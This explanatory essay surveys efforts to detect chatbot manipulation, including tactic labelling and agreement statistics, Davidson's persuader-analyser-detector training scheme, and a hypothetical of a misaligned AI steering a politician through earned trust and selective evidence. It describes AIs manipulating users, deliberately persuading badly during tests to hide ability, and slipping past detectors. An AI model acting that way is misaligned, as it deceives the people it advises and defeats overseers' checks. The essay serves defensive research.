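DISARM's labels could be accurate because the researchers controlled the chatbot and could read its plan before it replied. A bank that had told its chatbot to promote an expensive fund would have little reason to share such plans. A browser extension or another independent tool would have to identify the tactics from the chatbot's text alone.

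Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two of them separately labelled 100 replies, and then an AI classifier attempted the same task. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two researchers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, depending on what they were labelling. The classifier's agreement with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106.

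Two sets of labels can match in most cases and still have a kappa near zero. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studied persuasion and sycophancy in spoken conversations, a human coder judged that the AI used questions in all 19 test cases, and an AI judge found them in 17. They agreed 89.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because someone who marks every case "present" will agree with the AI judge in 17 of 19 cases whatever those cases contain. DISARM's classifier may similarly have applied some labels to nearly everything. Those labels would still be useless as warnings, because they wouldn't help people tell one reply from another.

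Other attempts have gone better, though not well enough to rely on. The AI judge that Akbulut and colleagues used to find manipulative replies was right 94.8% of the time on one labelled set, but matched human raters only 57.3% of the time on a separate challenge set. They suspect the raters were partly at fault, since experts agreed with the AI judge more. In Shen and colleagues' study, an AI judge's ratings of how manipulative a conversation was correlated with human ratings at 0.57. An AI judge in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), a study of a board game built on alliances and betrayal, agreed moderately with experts and did better than paid online annotators. Apologies and compliments were among the easiest tactics for it to recognise, but those are also the ones a user could most easily spot without help.

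Better models will probably improve these scores, but they can't remove people's disagreement about what counts as manipulation. "Most people your age have already started investing" might be a useful fact or an appeal to popularity, depending on whether it's true and why the adviser brought it up, which the text alone may not show. None of the 12 people in DISARM's early interviews flatly rejected a tag. Smith and colleagues find this encouraging, but people may also accept a plausible label because it looks official.

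An auditor with access to the system could avoid much of this difficulty by reading its instructions. In the fund experiment, the prompt named the provider to promote, so reading it would have been more informative than any analysis of rhetoric. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* recommends making disclosures of intent binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise misreport what its chatbot is for. Reading the instructions reveals an aim only if someone wrote it down, and a chatbot that learned to flatter or mislead during training may have no such instruction.

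### Training one AI to expose another's tricks

Davidson (2023), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposed a way to build a detector without waiting for a real manipulator to reveal its methods. His main concern was that advanced AI might manipulate its overseers, but the method would apply to ordinary chatbots too. It has four steps:

1. In a secure setting, train a "persuader" AI to convince people of both true and false statements whose answers the researchers already know. It may manipulate people if that helps.
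2. Train an "analyser" AI to study these conversations and describe the persuader's techniques in terms that people can understand and check.
3. Train simpler "detector" AIs to recognise those techniques, and teach people to recognise them too.
4. Use the detectors to monitor chatbots, to help people judge debates between AIs and to train new models not to manipulate.

The researchers then repeat the process with people who have a detector to help them, so the persuader has to find new tricks. They stop when it no longer finds any. They would release the detector but never the persuader, so Davidson hopes defenders would stay ahead of any new chatbot.

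The first step requires known answers so that researchers can tell manipulation from good argument by its results. Davidson calls a technique "symmetric" if it works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, and "asymmetric" if it works much better for truths. A detector could flag techniques that AIs use mainly when lying. Suppose an AI uses some technique three times as often when it is lying as when it is not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the technique would raise a 50% chance of a lie to 75%, but a 5% chance to only 14%. When lies are rare, a simple alarm would usually be false, so a detector would have to report how strong the evidence is.

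Supplying many factual claims worked best in the political experiments, but a warning about "many claims" would also appear on much honest advice. Davidson's method would usefully show that this technique is symmetric, but it wouldn't show which chatbot was misleading people.

Omissions are difficult for a similar reason. Davidson credits Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, with the example of a chatbot that avoids saying anything positive about a group in order to undermine it. No single reply contains a trick, but researchers could find the pattern by comparing many replies about different groups.

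Davidson also describes a way to cross-examine an AI without a list of tactics. The investigator copies the AI, changes the situation so that its stated reason no longer applies, and sees whether it still gives the same advice. In the fund experiment, an investigator could have swapped the two providers' fees. An honest adviser would have changed its recommendation, while one instructed to promote Provider A would have kept recommending A. For commercial advisers, this is probably the most practical idea in the proposal, although it requires access to the system.

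### Questions without an answer key

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, asked in a comment whether Davidson's proposal would work for philosophical questions. Researchers have no list of philosophical statements known to be true or false, and they disagree about which philosophical arguments are good. Some tricks might work only on such questions, in which case training on history or science would never reveal them.

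Lukas Finnveden replied that one of the few plausible ways to do better than having AI imitate human reasoning is to find methods of reasoning that work where people can check the answers, and apply them where they can't. He thinks people's ability to do philosophy came about in much this way, since evolution selected for practical success. Dai accepted that the approach might help but thought philosophy might involve a different kind of thinking, which practice on factual questions wouldn't improve.

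Dai's objection also applies to much everyday advice. The conversations in the DISARM experiment were about matters such as overwork, trusting companies with personal data and using AI for mental health support, which also have no agreed correct answers. Finnveden's reply is fairly convincing for tricks that don't depend on the subject, such as false urgency or an invented expert, but much less convincing for a subtle redefinition of what it means to be a good parent.

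Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, feared that the project would discover powerful techniques and hand them to criminals, advertisers and politicians. He compared it to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Davidson had listed leaks as a risk, and his plan depends on defences spreading faster than the techniques do. In experiments so far, explicit lists of tactics have added little to what persuasive models do anyway, which makes the danger look smaller. But a detector would also be less useful if few powerful techniques exist.

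### Advisers that seldom need tricks

Davidson doubted that his approach would work for AI far more intelligent than people. He guessed that it might let people supervise systems trained with about 100 times more effective computing power than they could otherwise manage, but not ones with "IQ 400". People might be unable to understand such a system's techniques, and it might deliberately persuade badly during testing to hide what it could do.

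*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that such an AI might not need any recognisable technique. In its example, an AI that has long given a politician excellent advice tells her that a trusted human adviser is secretly working against her. Her chief of staff has noticed the man's absences, a report criticises his record and letters from voters contradict his advice, but all of this evidence comes at least partly from the same AI. When she asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives her weak arguments. It doesn't flatter, threaten or hurry her, so there might be nothing for a system like DISARM to label.

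On this view, the AI manipulates the politician through trust it has earned, not the pushy salesmanship people usually picture. She believes it because believing it has served her well, and rivals who check everything would act more slowly than she does. The AI is the patient manipulator described earlier, but it also influences much of the evidence a user would consult to check its claims. It manipulates mostly by omitting and selecting information, which Davidson's detectors are weak at catching.

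The essay presents a hypothetical scenario rather than evidence, and it deliberately assumes the worst case, in which an AI wants to deceive, is much more capable than people and may cooperate with other AIs. It doesn't claim that such an AI could make people believe whatever it wanted. The politician could also ask her adviser where he had been, or have someone without access to the AI look at his record. In his second comment, Dearnaley suggested that people evolved to resist deception by minds like their own, so a really effective trick would probably require superhuman ability. This offers some further hope, but little if AI acquires that ability. Current chatbots also already out-persuade champion debaters without any such trick.

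The essay's proposed defences rely less on users recognising manipulation. Governments could avoid large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate, use AIs with conflicting goals to check one another, and have outside researchers test models for lying and publicise the results. The essay describes these as partial measures and predicts that some people would dismiss an exposed lie as an ordinary mistake. It also suggests keeping some social media for humans only. For the politician in the example, the most useful safeguard would probably be a source of information about her staff that had never passed through her AI.
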